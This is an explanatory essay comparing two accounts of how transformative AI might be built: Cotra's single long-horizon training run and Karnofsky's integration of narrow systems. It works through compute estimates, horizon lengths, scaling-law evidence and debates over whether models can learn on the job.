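# Does transformative AI require one long trial-and-error training run, or could it emerge from integrating narrow systems?

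## Two accounts of how transformative AI could be built

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend on assumptions about how developers would build it, and two accounts have shaped that discussion since 2020. In the first, a developer trains one enormous model by trial and error on the hardest and longest tasks that people do. In the second, narrower systems spread through the economy, improve as their makers earn money and collect data from them, and eventually do the work that matters between them. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based a 2020 forecast on the first account. Holden Karnofsky, the organisation's co-chief executive, described the second in 2021 and thought it closer to what would happen, but he continued to rely on Cotra's forecast.

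### The size of the change

Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" for AI that brings on a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and says that most people who encounter this definition underestimate the scale of change it describes. People who talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually mean something much smaller. On six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, the change that followed the first industrial revolution far exceeds anything around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. In a conversation with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra described transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles in two and a half years instead of the current twenty-five or so.

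In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky focused on one kind of potentially transformative AI, which can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He called it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He reasoned that the supply of human minds limits the pace of innovation, and that software would remove this limit if it could do what those minds do and be copied by people or by itself. Such software could still be worse than people at many other things, so the standard is lower than "artificial general intelligence" in the common sense of a program that does everything a human can.

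Both definitions describe transformative AI by its effects on the world and leave open how it is built. Cotra referred to a program "or set of software programs", and Karnofsky allowed for a single system or a collection of systems.

### Training, and narrow and general systems

Most recent AI is built on neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that start out random. During training, the network produces an answer or an action, a signal indicates how good it was, and an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly toward values that would have scored better. Karnofsky illustrates this with AlphaZero, a system that mastered chess and Go. It began by playing random moves against itself. After each game, the algorithm strengthened the link between the positions that had come up and the side that had won. After a very large number of games, the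 network could tell promising positions from poor ones and choose its moves accordingly.

A training run is one continuous process of this sort. The computation it requires grows with the size of the network and the amount of experience the network needs, so Cotra's forecast depends heavily on the length of the tasks.

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots and coding agents, go through more than one kind of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, and an algorithm corrects it after each prediction. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it toward behaviour that earned a reward. AlphaZero learned this way, with wins as the reward. For a language model, reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and is one of several techniques that developers collectively call "post-training".

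A narrow system handles one kind of task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities in AI safety, gives self-driving cars as its example, and Karnofsky in 2021 mentioned voice recognition, translation and search. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define general-purpose AI as models and systems that perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The distinction is less clear in practice, because developers often adapt a general model to a single domain. A firm that buys an assistant for reviewing contracts may be using a general model adapted for that work. General models are also uneven in ability. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading ones answer expert questions in mathematics and science but still make mistakes when counting the objects in a picture.

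### Two different horizons

Writers on this subject use "horizon" for two quantities that are easy to confuse, because both are measured in time and both increase with task length.

Cotra defines the effective horizon length of a learning problem as the average amount of data a model must process before anyone can tell, with a chosen degree of confidence, whether a small change to the model helped or hurt. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reproduces this definition. She measured the length in subjective seconds. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person would in one second, which for reading means three or four words. If a model learning the strategy game StarCraft finds out only at the end of a ten-minute game whether it has won, each game yields one data point, and the effective horizon is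 about ten minutes, or 600 subjective seconds.

The length of a learning problem depends on the feedback the model gets as well as on how long the task takes. Cotra gave Filan the example of making coffee, which involves walking to the kitchen, putting on a pot, waiting and pouring. If a developer also rewards each step in the right direction, the learning problem is shorter than if they judge only the finished cup, even though the coffee takes just as long to make. Noisy outcomes and rare but important situations make the learning problem longer, because the model needs more experience to distinguish improvement from luck.

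Time horizon is a score for a finished system. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. They paid skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and timed them. The tasks ranged in length from about one second to thirty hours. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds, for example, while making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster takes about eight hours. The researchers then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted, for each model, the curve

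p = σ(β · (log h − log t)).

p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The values of β and h come from the fit. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, because the bracket is zero when t equals h.

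*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, gives a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so this is not how long GPT-5 works unattended. Its success also varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between ninety minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above sixteen hours.

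A model can learn almost entirely from feedback that arrives within seconds and still have a time horizon of hours. AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, guessed in 2025 that training was perhaps 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else. The group also hypothesized that models fail at long tasks because they have had so little practice at them, since such practice is slow to run and hard to grade. If that is right, models will need long-horizon training before they can do long-horizon work. But if what they learn from short tasks carries over to long ones, their ability to do long tasks depends much less on such training. Much of the disagreement between the two accounts is about how much carries over.

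### Karnofsky's statement of the two accounts

In her draft report, usually known as Bio Anchors, Cotra mainly tried to estimate when a developer could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would have an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution if many copies of it were running. She used the human brain to estimate how large such a model would have to be. In the post announcing the report, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

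She told Filan that the single model was a proxy, concrete enough to put a cost on. She did not claim that transformative AI would be built this way. Developers might combine several specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written code, into a transformative system before anyone could train a single transformative model. Transformative AI could also take longer than the computation estimate suggests if data or training environments ran short.

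Karnofsky made the same point more bluntly in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He wrote that Bio Anchors "acts as if" developers will build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on tasks that demand a lot of computation, and that they almost certainly won't. To explain the idea, he had earlier described an extreme version of such training, in which an AI would play a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves would include downloading papers and designing experiments, and a panel of human judges would rate how much the play was speeding up science. He called this wildly impractical compared with how he thought things would go.

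His own guess was that development would start with narrow systems that prove useful at a limited set of tasks, as some already had. Their success would attract money, data and attention, and they would gradually take on more of the surrounding work, helped by better designs as well as larger training runs. At some point, a combination of AIs would be able to automate enough of science and technology to be transformative. There would be no "master run" in which one AI learned the hardest and broadest tasks by blind trial and error.

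The two accounts are awkward to compare. The single-run account has a detailed quantitative model, but the model's creator treated its central assumption as a stand-in. Karnofsky actually expected the integration account, but he offered it in a few bullet points that began "If I had to guess" and didn't estimate the cost of any stage.

Karnofsky saw no conflict in using one account to forecast while believing the other. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, his lay summary of Bio Anchors, he called Bio Anchors the forecast he found most informative. He used it to set a rough limit on how long transformative AI would take to arrive. If the most wasteful method of training becomes affordable by some date, and researchers have had decades to look for better ones, he would be surprised if nobody had built transformative AI by then. Epoch AI calls this a "soft upper bound".

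The estimate is soft because one long trial-and-error training run might not produce transformative AI. Karnofsky accepted that some tasks may not be learnable even with huge amounts of trial and error, and that giving an AI millions of attempts at something like running a research project could be prohibitively difficult. The estimate's assumptions can also be wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports that Cotra underestimated how fast effective computation would grow each year.

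### Three questions inside one disagreement

In his remark about the master run, Karnofsky rejects a single run, a single AI, and blind trial and error. Someone could agree with him about one of these and not the others, so each is worth considering separately.

The speed and cost of training depend on whether a model must learn from rewards that arrive only at the end of long tasks. A model may be able to learn to direct a research programme only by directing many of them and finding out months later how they went, which would make training slow and extremely expensive. If predicting text and doing short, quickly graded exercises can teach most of the skill, training would cost several orders of magnitude less.

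AI might gain the ability to automate research in a single training run, or it might build up that ability over dozens of runs, each adding a little.

The question about the finished product is whether one model must have all those abilities. A laboratory might give all its work to copies of one model, or it might pass the work among a system that reads the literature, another that designs molecules and a third that checks statistics.

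The answers can combine in several ways:

| Route to transformative AI | Rewards only at the end of long tasks? | One decisive run? | One model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integration account | No | No | No |
| One giant run on text prediction | No | Yes | Yes |
| Specialists that each learn from results months later | Yes | No | No |
| One general model, improved release by release | No | No | Yes |

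Some combinations are more natural than others. Abilities spread across many separate models will nearly always have come from many training runs. But the first question is independent of the other two, and Cotra left it open. She always assumed one big model, but she considered effective horizons from one subjective second to a billion subjective seconds (about 32 years). The third route in the table is roughly the short end of her range.

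The last row fits neither account well. Suppose a company pretrains a language model on text and then gives it reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics problems, most of which a program can mark within minutes. The company sells access to the model, sees where customers' work goes wrong, and adds exercises of that kind before the next release. Ten releases later, the model can run a research project from start to finish. It is a single general model, as in Bio Anchors, but its training never depended on feedback that took months to arrive, and no single run produced its abilities. Karnofsky would have been right about the gradual broadening and the lack of a decisive run, but wrong to expect a collection of different systems, and the model was never narrow in the way that a speech recogniser is.

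Recent practice looks much like this. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR published time horizons for five OpenAI models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, though more computation in initial training still helps. This counts against the idea of one decisive run, but it is not evidence that narrow systems are merging into something general, because the models that are improving were already general.

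What counts as one run is debatable. Several releases can share the same pretrained base, and a defender of the single-run account could say that training the expensive base produced the important capabilities and later training only refined them. Comparing each release with the one before is a fairer test than counting version numbers. If the earlier model could already do most of what the later one does, then no single run was decisive, however much any of them cost.

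## What brute-force training on long tasks would cost

Suppose a developer did attempt one decisive run, on a model about as large as a human brain. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated what that would take. If a year of experience had to pass before anyone could tell whether a small change to the model had helped, training would need about 10³⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications in which researchers count computation. If half a minute of experience were enough, it would need about 10³¹. Both figures assume the training methods of 2020, and both come from one short formula:

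training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. Each data point is one effective horizon of experience, and the model needs K·P^α data points, a number that grows with P. Cotra estimated the constants K and α from earlier research on training. Multiplying H by K·P^α gives the total subjective time the model spends in training, and multiplying that by F gives the total training computation.

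### How large the model is

Cotra's central value for F is 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. She began with the human brain, drawing on a study of its computing power by Joe Carlsmith, her colleague at Open Philanthropy. Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so she had to define what the comparison meant. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, explained her definition in a summary he posted under *Draft report on AI timelines*. Suppose evolutionary history were run again with every neuron replaced by N small arithmetic units, each performing one operation per second. The comparison depends on how large N would have to be for roughly human-level intelligence to evolve over a similar period. Cotra estimated the brain's computing power at between 10¹³ and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with a median of 10¹⁵.

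She then raised the median tenfold to allow for how well 2020 software used its computation. A figure based on the brain alone would have been the same in 1980, implying that software had not improved in forty years. The evidence for the size of the adjustment was thin and mixed. Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, had found that human-made devices tend to use energy a hundred to a thousand times less efficiently than their natural counterparts. But AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system that used about as much computation as a bee's brain, struck her as about as sophisticated as a bee. A transformative model could also do without many skills that our ancestors needed to survive, which she guessed would reduce the computation needed tenfold. The final adjustment was a judgement call, so she widened her uncertainty by a factor of a hundred.

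The parameter count follows from F. A typical neural network performs 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it processes an input, which is called a forward pass. Cotra thought a model working at human speed would make 0.1 to 10 forward passes per second. Synapses in the brain fire roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and the quickest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters.

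She expected researchers to limit the number of parameters, because smaller models need less data, and settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. That gives roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a human brain. It is about 1,700 times as many as in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which has 175 billion.

### How much experience it needs

The exponent α describes how quickly the need for data grows as models get larger. At α = 1, a model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the data. Much of the theory of machine learning points to that value, but experiments gave different ones. According to Shah, one study of language models suggested 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, while another covering many kinds of learning problem suggested 1.39. Cotra gave more weight to the language-model study because it measured how much data a model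 needs to reach a given accuracy. The other measured how much data it takes before a model can no longer overfit, which is less relevant to what good performance requires. Her median estimate for α was 0.8.

With α at 0.8, a model ten times as large needs about 6.3 times as many data points. It also uses about ten times as much computation on each one, so the whole run takes about 63 times as much computation.

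According to Shah, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 10¹³ data points. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* gave Cotra's median as 2.2 × 10¹³. In a worked example, Cotra set the constant K to 1,700, which would imply about 6.5 × 10¹⁴. The highest of these figures is 65 times the lowest, a large gap, but small compared with the range she allowed for H.

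These estimates all far exceed what people need. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 32 years, or only about a billion seconds. Cotra's lowest estimate for training a brain-sized model is ten million times as much compute, mainly because the model needs tens of trillions of data points, even when each is short.

Most of the evidence on data came from systems that learn from a fixed set of examples with known answers. For a model that acts for a while before it receives feedback, Cotra counted one attempt lasting a full effective horizon as one example and kept the same constants. Shah noted that estimating the constants from reinforcement learning runs instead can change the result by about a factor of ten.

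### What a longer horizon adds

H was the input Cotra was least certain about. She divided its possible values into three ranges, each spanning a factor of a thousand. Within each range she used a log-uniform distribution, so 1 to 10 seconds is as likely as 10 to 100. The table lists her median compute estimates and their price at 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a rate she called optimistic for 2020.

| Horizon | Range of H | Median H | Median training cost | Price |
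|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP | $100 trillion |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | $300,000 trillion |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP | $1 billion trillion |

The bottom of the short range is close to the horizon of the problems with the quickest feedback that researchers had already trained models on. The top of the long range is longer than prehistoric people took to grow up and have children. Cotra chose that upper limit because natural selection may have needed whole generations to sort better learners from worse ones.

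Training compute is proportional to H if everything else stays the same. A year is about a million times as long as 32 seconds, so increasing H from 32 seconds to a year should multiply the compute by about a million, but her published medians differ by a factor of ten million.

Part of the explanation might be how Cotra combined her inputs. She gave each uncertain input a probability distribution, combined the distributions, and took the median of the result, which need not equal the product of the separate medians. Shah multiplied the medians and got H × 10²⁹ FLOP, whereas her distributions centre on H × 10³⁰, and he suspected that the difference in method was why. But it can't account for the extra gap between the ranges. If H becomes a thousand times larger and no other input changes, every value in the distribution of required compute becomes a thousand times larger, including the median.

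Rounding probably accounts for the rest. H × 10³⁰ is about 3 × 10³¹ for the short horizon and 3 × 10³⁷ for the long one, and on a logarithmic scale both lie about midway between two powers of ten. Cotra's figures fit if she rounded the short-horizon cost down and the long-horizon cost up. Epoch AI, summarising the same estimates, gives 10³² and 10³⁷, which fit if the short-horizon cost was rounded up and the long-horizon cost down. The long-horizon cost is about a million times the short-horizon cost before rounding, and that ratio is a better guide than the ratio between either pair of rounded figures.

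In 2021 Karnofsky estimated that training a brain-sized model on tasks where each try took "days, weeks, or months" would cost around a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. At Cotra's estimate of FLOP per dollar, that would buy 10³⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to a horizon of a little over a day. Her median for the long range would cost a thousand times more than Karnofsky's figure.

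### A model that learns a new game as fast as a person

Cotra illustrated the formula with a smaller case, the cost of training a model that learns new video games at human speed. People can pick up an unfamiliar game in a few hours. In 2020 no model could, although AlphaStar had mastered StarCraft after 400,000 subjective years of practice. Training a model to learn quickly in general, instead of training it on one game, is called meta-learning.

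She set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds, on the reasoning that it takes about an hour of play to see whether one model picks up games faster than another. For size, she looked to animals. Mice can learn complex behaviours, while the evidence for smaller animals is more ambiguous, so she assumed a model larger than a bee's brain and about a tenth the size of a mouse's. That meant 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, the number of data points is

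1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰

and the cost of the run is

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

(Her report has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs in this calculation, but the answer she gives follows from 3 × 10⁹.)

The model would play for 65 billion subjective hours, or more than seven million years. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the run would cost $200 million. AlphaStar's final training run, which Cotra took to be the most expensive in any published paper at the time, cost about $1 million. She concluded that it was unsurprising that nobody had trained such a model, since nobody would pay $200 million for one that was good at learning new video games. The failure of meta-learning so far was therefore weak evidence that it couldn't work.

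She used the same example against a route to transformative AI that would need less compute. Evolution searched over genomes, which are small, and a genome then directs the growth of a large brain. Perhaps researchers could similarly train only about 750 million parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome, while the model still performed 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. Even with horizons of one to 32 years, the median compute required would be about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, some 30,000 times less than her long-horizon estimate.

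But a mouse's genome is about as long as a human's. If genome size determined how much practice was needed, 750 million hours of play should have been enough for the game-learning model, and would have cost two to three million dollars. Researchers had tried and failed to build models that learn complex new skills within minutes, which Cotra considered substantial evidence against the idea. She also doubted that anyone could design such a network soon, because each of its parameters would have to account for millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in existing designs.

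### The run Cotra imagined

The long-horizon run she described in most detail was a kind of artificial evolution. A developer places many copies of one agent in a wide variety of rich simulated worlds, where they compete and cooperate for reward. Each episode lasts several subjective years. Reinforcement learning or an evolutionary algorithm then adjusts the agent toward whatever earned the most reward over the whole episode, and another episode begins.

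Other agents might supply the difficulty. An agent that plans or persuades slightly better than its rivals wins allies and outmanoeuvres enemies, so rivals must improve to keep up, and the contest gets harder without anyone designing harder problems. Cotra cited a small OpenAI experiment of this kind, in which teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simple simulated world. Over many games, they developed strategies and counter-strategies that nobody had taught them.

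Cotra also described a version without competition, in which a model spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem or write a novel, and a human overseer then judges the result. Both versions are expensive because the model has to run for subjective years to produce each data point.

### Costs outside the formula

The formula covers the computation the model itself performs during the final run. According to Shah's summary, the total cost of a project, including earlier experiments and researchers' time, is 10 to 100 times the cost of the final run, and Cotra expected this ratio to fall to between 2 and 10 as runs became more expensive.

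It also has no term for running the simulated world. This omission hardly matters for a model that works only with text, code, images or sound, because its "world" is a stream of data. Cotra was less sure about richer settings. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum post on this omission, includes a passage in which she observed that game-playing agents and the games they played used similar amounts of computation. She expected that larger models would still have plenty to learn in the same games, and that where several agents had to interact, all of them could be copies of one model.

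Replies to the post about Cotra's most extreme estimate, 10⁴¹ FLOP to repeat the whole of natural selection, show how much depends on the level of detail. One commenter calculated that providing a computer as powerful as a high-end graphics card for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface would not noticeably raise the total. But Cotra's estimate assumes about 10²¹ tiny worm-like animals alive at any time, and giving each of them its own graphics card would raise the computation required about ten-millionfold. A self-play run for scientific ability presumably wouldn't have to simulate these animals, but it would need worlds in which doing science well is the way to win, and nobody knows how detailed those would have to be.

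Training also requires a supply of attempts to learn from, and Cotra assumed that the cost of obtaining this data would be negligible compared with the cost of computation. For text, that assumption looked doubtful even for short tasks, since the commenter who cited her median of 22 trillion data points compared it with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text. Long tasks pose a harder problem. If 22 trillion novels or research projects had to be judged and human overseers looked at only one in a million, they would still have 22 million to read.

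The FLOP count also omits elapsed time. It is the same whether a run takes a week or a century, but a developer can't wait a year for each year-long attempt. Cotra therefore expected a long-horizon model to run far faster than a person, making thousands of forward passes per second, so that a few subjective years might take a few hours. If an episode of three subjective years took three hours, about 2,900 could run back to back in a calendar year. Even at that speed, completing 22 trillion episodes in a year would require running some 7.5 billion at once. Only a tiny part of the training could involve human interaction or other processes that can't be sped up, such as the growth of a real cell culture, although a developer could speed up a simulated laboratory.

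### Does cost really grow this way?

Researchers have since tested two parts of the formula, starting with data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between the two. They found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, which corresponds to α = 1. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of computation as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size but trained on about four times as much text, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

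Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other groups have confirmed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, though one of them found that better text lowers the ideal ratio of tokens to parameters. Cotra acknowledged in her 2022 update that data should grow in proportion to parameters rather than to their 0.8th power.

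At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about 270 times the 22 trillion data points attributed to Cotra's original estimate. Taken literally, this means that discovering how to get better models from the same computation increased the computation needed for transformative AI by the same factor. That is implausible, and the error probably comes from holding the parameter count, P, fixed. Cotra set the model's size by comparison with the brain and then asked how much data it needed. If smaller models trained on more data can match larger ones, the model may not have to be brain-sized.

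A commenter on the update made this argument, adding that brains may be large because animals can't easily get more experience, since doubling it would mean living twice as long. Another replied that a larger model still learns faster from new data. For an AI that has to master unfamiliar research fields, learning speed may well be what matters, so the Chinchilla result doesn't settle whether Cotra's total was too high or too low.

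The other test concerned H. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) reports experiments on simple video games, on the team battle game Dota 2, and on a toy problem built from images of handwritten digits. Performance improved with model size and experience along regular curves in all of them, which supports using a formula of this general kind for reinforcement learning. The toy problem let the researchers vary how far ahead the learning algorithm looked for rewards. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a discussion of the paper, explains that the number of samples required was not simply proportional to this horizon. It was the sum of a fixed amount that depended on the task and an amount proportional to the horizon:

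samples = a + b·h

The difference can be large. Suppose a model needs 100 samples when h is 1, of which 99 belong to the fixed part. At a horizon of a million, proportional scaling would predict 100 million samples, whereas the sum gives just over one million. Cotra's method resembles the proportional calculation, because she estimated data requirements largely from language models, which get feedback on every token, and then multiplied by H. How many fewer samples real tasks would need depends on a and b, which nobody has measured for anything like scientific research. The toy problem also omits the scarcity of rewards in most long tasks, which would raise the number of samples again.

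*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, gives a theoretical reason to expect tasks with longer horizons to require more training. In reinforcement learning, a longer horizon makes each estimate of how to improve the model noisier, so the algorithm needs proportionally more samples to average the noise away. However, the post tentatively concludes that forecasters can't use horizon length to calculate the cost of transformative AI, mainly because they have no good way to find the right horizon length for a real task. For example, running a company seems to have feedback loops of months or years, perhaps a hundred million times longer than those for balancing a pole on one's hand, but a new manager probably learns much of the job from meetings, sales calls and monthly accounts, long before anyone knows whether the company has succeeded.

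## Why long trial and error might be needed

A new manager can learn the job from meetings and monthly accounts because she already knows how to learn. Cotra's main reason for taking year-long horizons seriously was that a model might have to acquire this ability first, and that acquiring it might be slow. Her argument has four steps:

1. To transform the world on its own, a single model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.
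2. The learning rules that researchers write by hand are far less efficient than people, and they haven't been improving quickly.
3. Researchers would therefore need meta-learning, using such a rule to find a model with its own, better way of learning.
4. Natural selection shaped the human ability to learn over generations lasting months or years, so it may take that much experience to tell a better learner from a slightly worse one.

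Cotra called generation length a "naive" default and thought the true horizon could be much shorter. In this argument, she took only the length of each trial from evolution. She made a separate estimate for repeating all of natural selection, which she considered less plausible.

### How much practice training takes

The hand-written rule Cotra had in mind is gradient descent, the standard algorithm for making the small parameter changes that make up training. It makes the same kind of adjustment whatever the example. Cotra suggested that people learn faster because they can reason about what a piece of evidence implies. For example, a person whose cake fails because the oven was cold can work out that only the temperature needs to change.

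In 2020, AI systems needed far more experience than people to learn. Professional Dota 2 players train for a few years, while OpenAI's Dota system played for 7,000 subjective years. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet the model was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that they would soon write a rule that learned as efficiently as people.

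Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, made a similar comparison for newer models in its June 2026 piece *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He estimated that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, whereas developers train leading models on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens. It wasn't clear to him that training had become much more efficient in recent years; developers had mainly found more and better data.

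One objection is that children also learn from what they see and touch. Patel accepted that this might bring their total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but he pointed out that people who are blind or deaf from an early age have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Another objection is that brains are larger than today's models, and larger models need less data. The Chinchilla researchers described a model's prediction error with a formula of this form:

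error = E + A/P^a + B/D^b

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Making the model infinitely large would remove the middle term and leave the data term unchanged. Patel calculated that even this would reduce the data needed to reach the same error by only a factor of about ten, which is far too little to close the gap.

Cotra's claim about hand-written rules has therefore held up well. How much this matters is less clear, because a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over billions of uses. Patel notes that nobody would train a person who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Training a model that needs to read that much can still be a good investment.

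### Learning from the context

Language models also learn without changing their parameters, through in-context learning. They do this using the text in their context window, which is all the text a model can take into account at one time, including the user's instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. If a prompt explains an invented notation and gives three examples, the model can often use the notation correctly in a fourth. The model loses what it learned this way when the session ends.

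Next-token prediction favors this ability because many documents introduce something, such as a character's name or a symbol in a proof, and then keep using it. A model that picks these up from the opening paragraphs predicts later paragraphs better, and gradient descent strengthens whatever made that possible. So Cotra was right that a crude learning rule could find a model with a better way of learning. But the model got feedback on every token, so it acquired this much of the ability without long-horizon reward.

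She knew about this in 2020 and didn't think it mattered much. Most of the tasks GPT-3 learned from examples were ones a person would understand from the description alone and finish in under a minute. She was interested in skills that take people hours or months to acquire, like playing an unfamiliar video game or working in a new field of research.

Context windows have grown since then, from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to a million or more in some models by 2025. In February 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a million tokens "can be days of human learning". At four words a second, a million words take about 70 hours to read, or nearly two working weeks. He compared in-context learning to learning on the job, but said it was a little weaker and shorter-term. He thinks the training that comes before it lies somewhere between evolution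 and a person's own learning.

Six months of full-time reading at that speed would come to about 14 million words. Amodei thought reaching such lengths was an engineering problem, since developers would have to train models on longer contexts and find enough memory to run them. He also acknowledged that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones.

### The dispute over learning on the job

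Patel (2025) argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that this kind of learning was not enough. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools from language models for his podcast. They could rewrite transcripts and pick out clips, but only at about a five-out-of-ten level, and they didn't improve with practice as his human editors had. A model might start to understand his taste after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but it had forgotten by the next session.

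His analogy was a saxophone lesson in which each student leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. He argued that no set of notes would be good enough, and that users could give a model only notes. He guessed that if AI progress stopped at that point, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

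Nathan Lambert replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Patel was asking for a more human kind of AI than anyone needed. He considered the difficulty "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Hardly anyone, he said, had put all the relevant background for their job into a form that a model could read. Everything he had published on Interconnects came to only about 500,000 tokens, which already fit into one context window. He expected models with longer contexts, stored memories and better retrieval to look just like they were learning continually, even if their parameters never changed.

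Amodei's evidence came from programming. He said that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code, and that people who complained about its coding agent seldom cited its lack of a year's experience at the company. He added that a person might need six months to learn a large codebase, but the model could read it. Patel replied that a codebase is an unusually complete record of what a programmer has to know, and that few other jobs have such a record.

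His video editors, for example, learn over months what his audience enjoys, and much of that knowledge comes from watching footage. An hour of video takes up about a million tokens, which fills a context window that could hold nearly two weeks of reading. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable model could look through old interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions online, and ask the staff about the rest. He guessed that this was one to three years away.

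Another reply is that developers can retrain models often, so that they already know how to do common jobs when they are deployed. Developers do a lot of this, and some companies now exist to build exercises that teach models to navigate a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that this training would be pointless if models were close to learning like people, because they could pick up such skills at work. But he later accepted that it could still be worthwhile, since many firms need the same common tasks done and one round of training serves them all.

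Retraining works less well for knowledge that only one firm has. The code editor Cursor has a model that keeps learning from which of its suggested edits users accept, but it gets more than 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from all of them. In June 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argued that a single user's work produces far too little data for this method. The context can't simply keep growing either, because it takes too much memory. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, while its parameters store only about 0.075 bits for each token it was trained on, some 35 million times less. Dwarkesh Patel thought that this compression was part of learning itself, because people get better at a job by keeping a few lessons from each day and forgetting most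 of the rest.

The remedy that interested him most was self-distillation. After a long session, the developer trains the original model, without the session in its context, to match the predictions it makes with the whole session in context. This stores the session's lessons in the parameters. Every token provides a training signal, so the developer doesn't have to wait for the project to succeed or fail. If this works, a model could learn on the job without any long-horizon reward, and Cotra's year-long trials could be unnecessary even if Patel is right that such learning matters.

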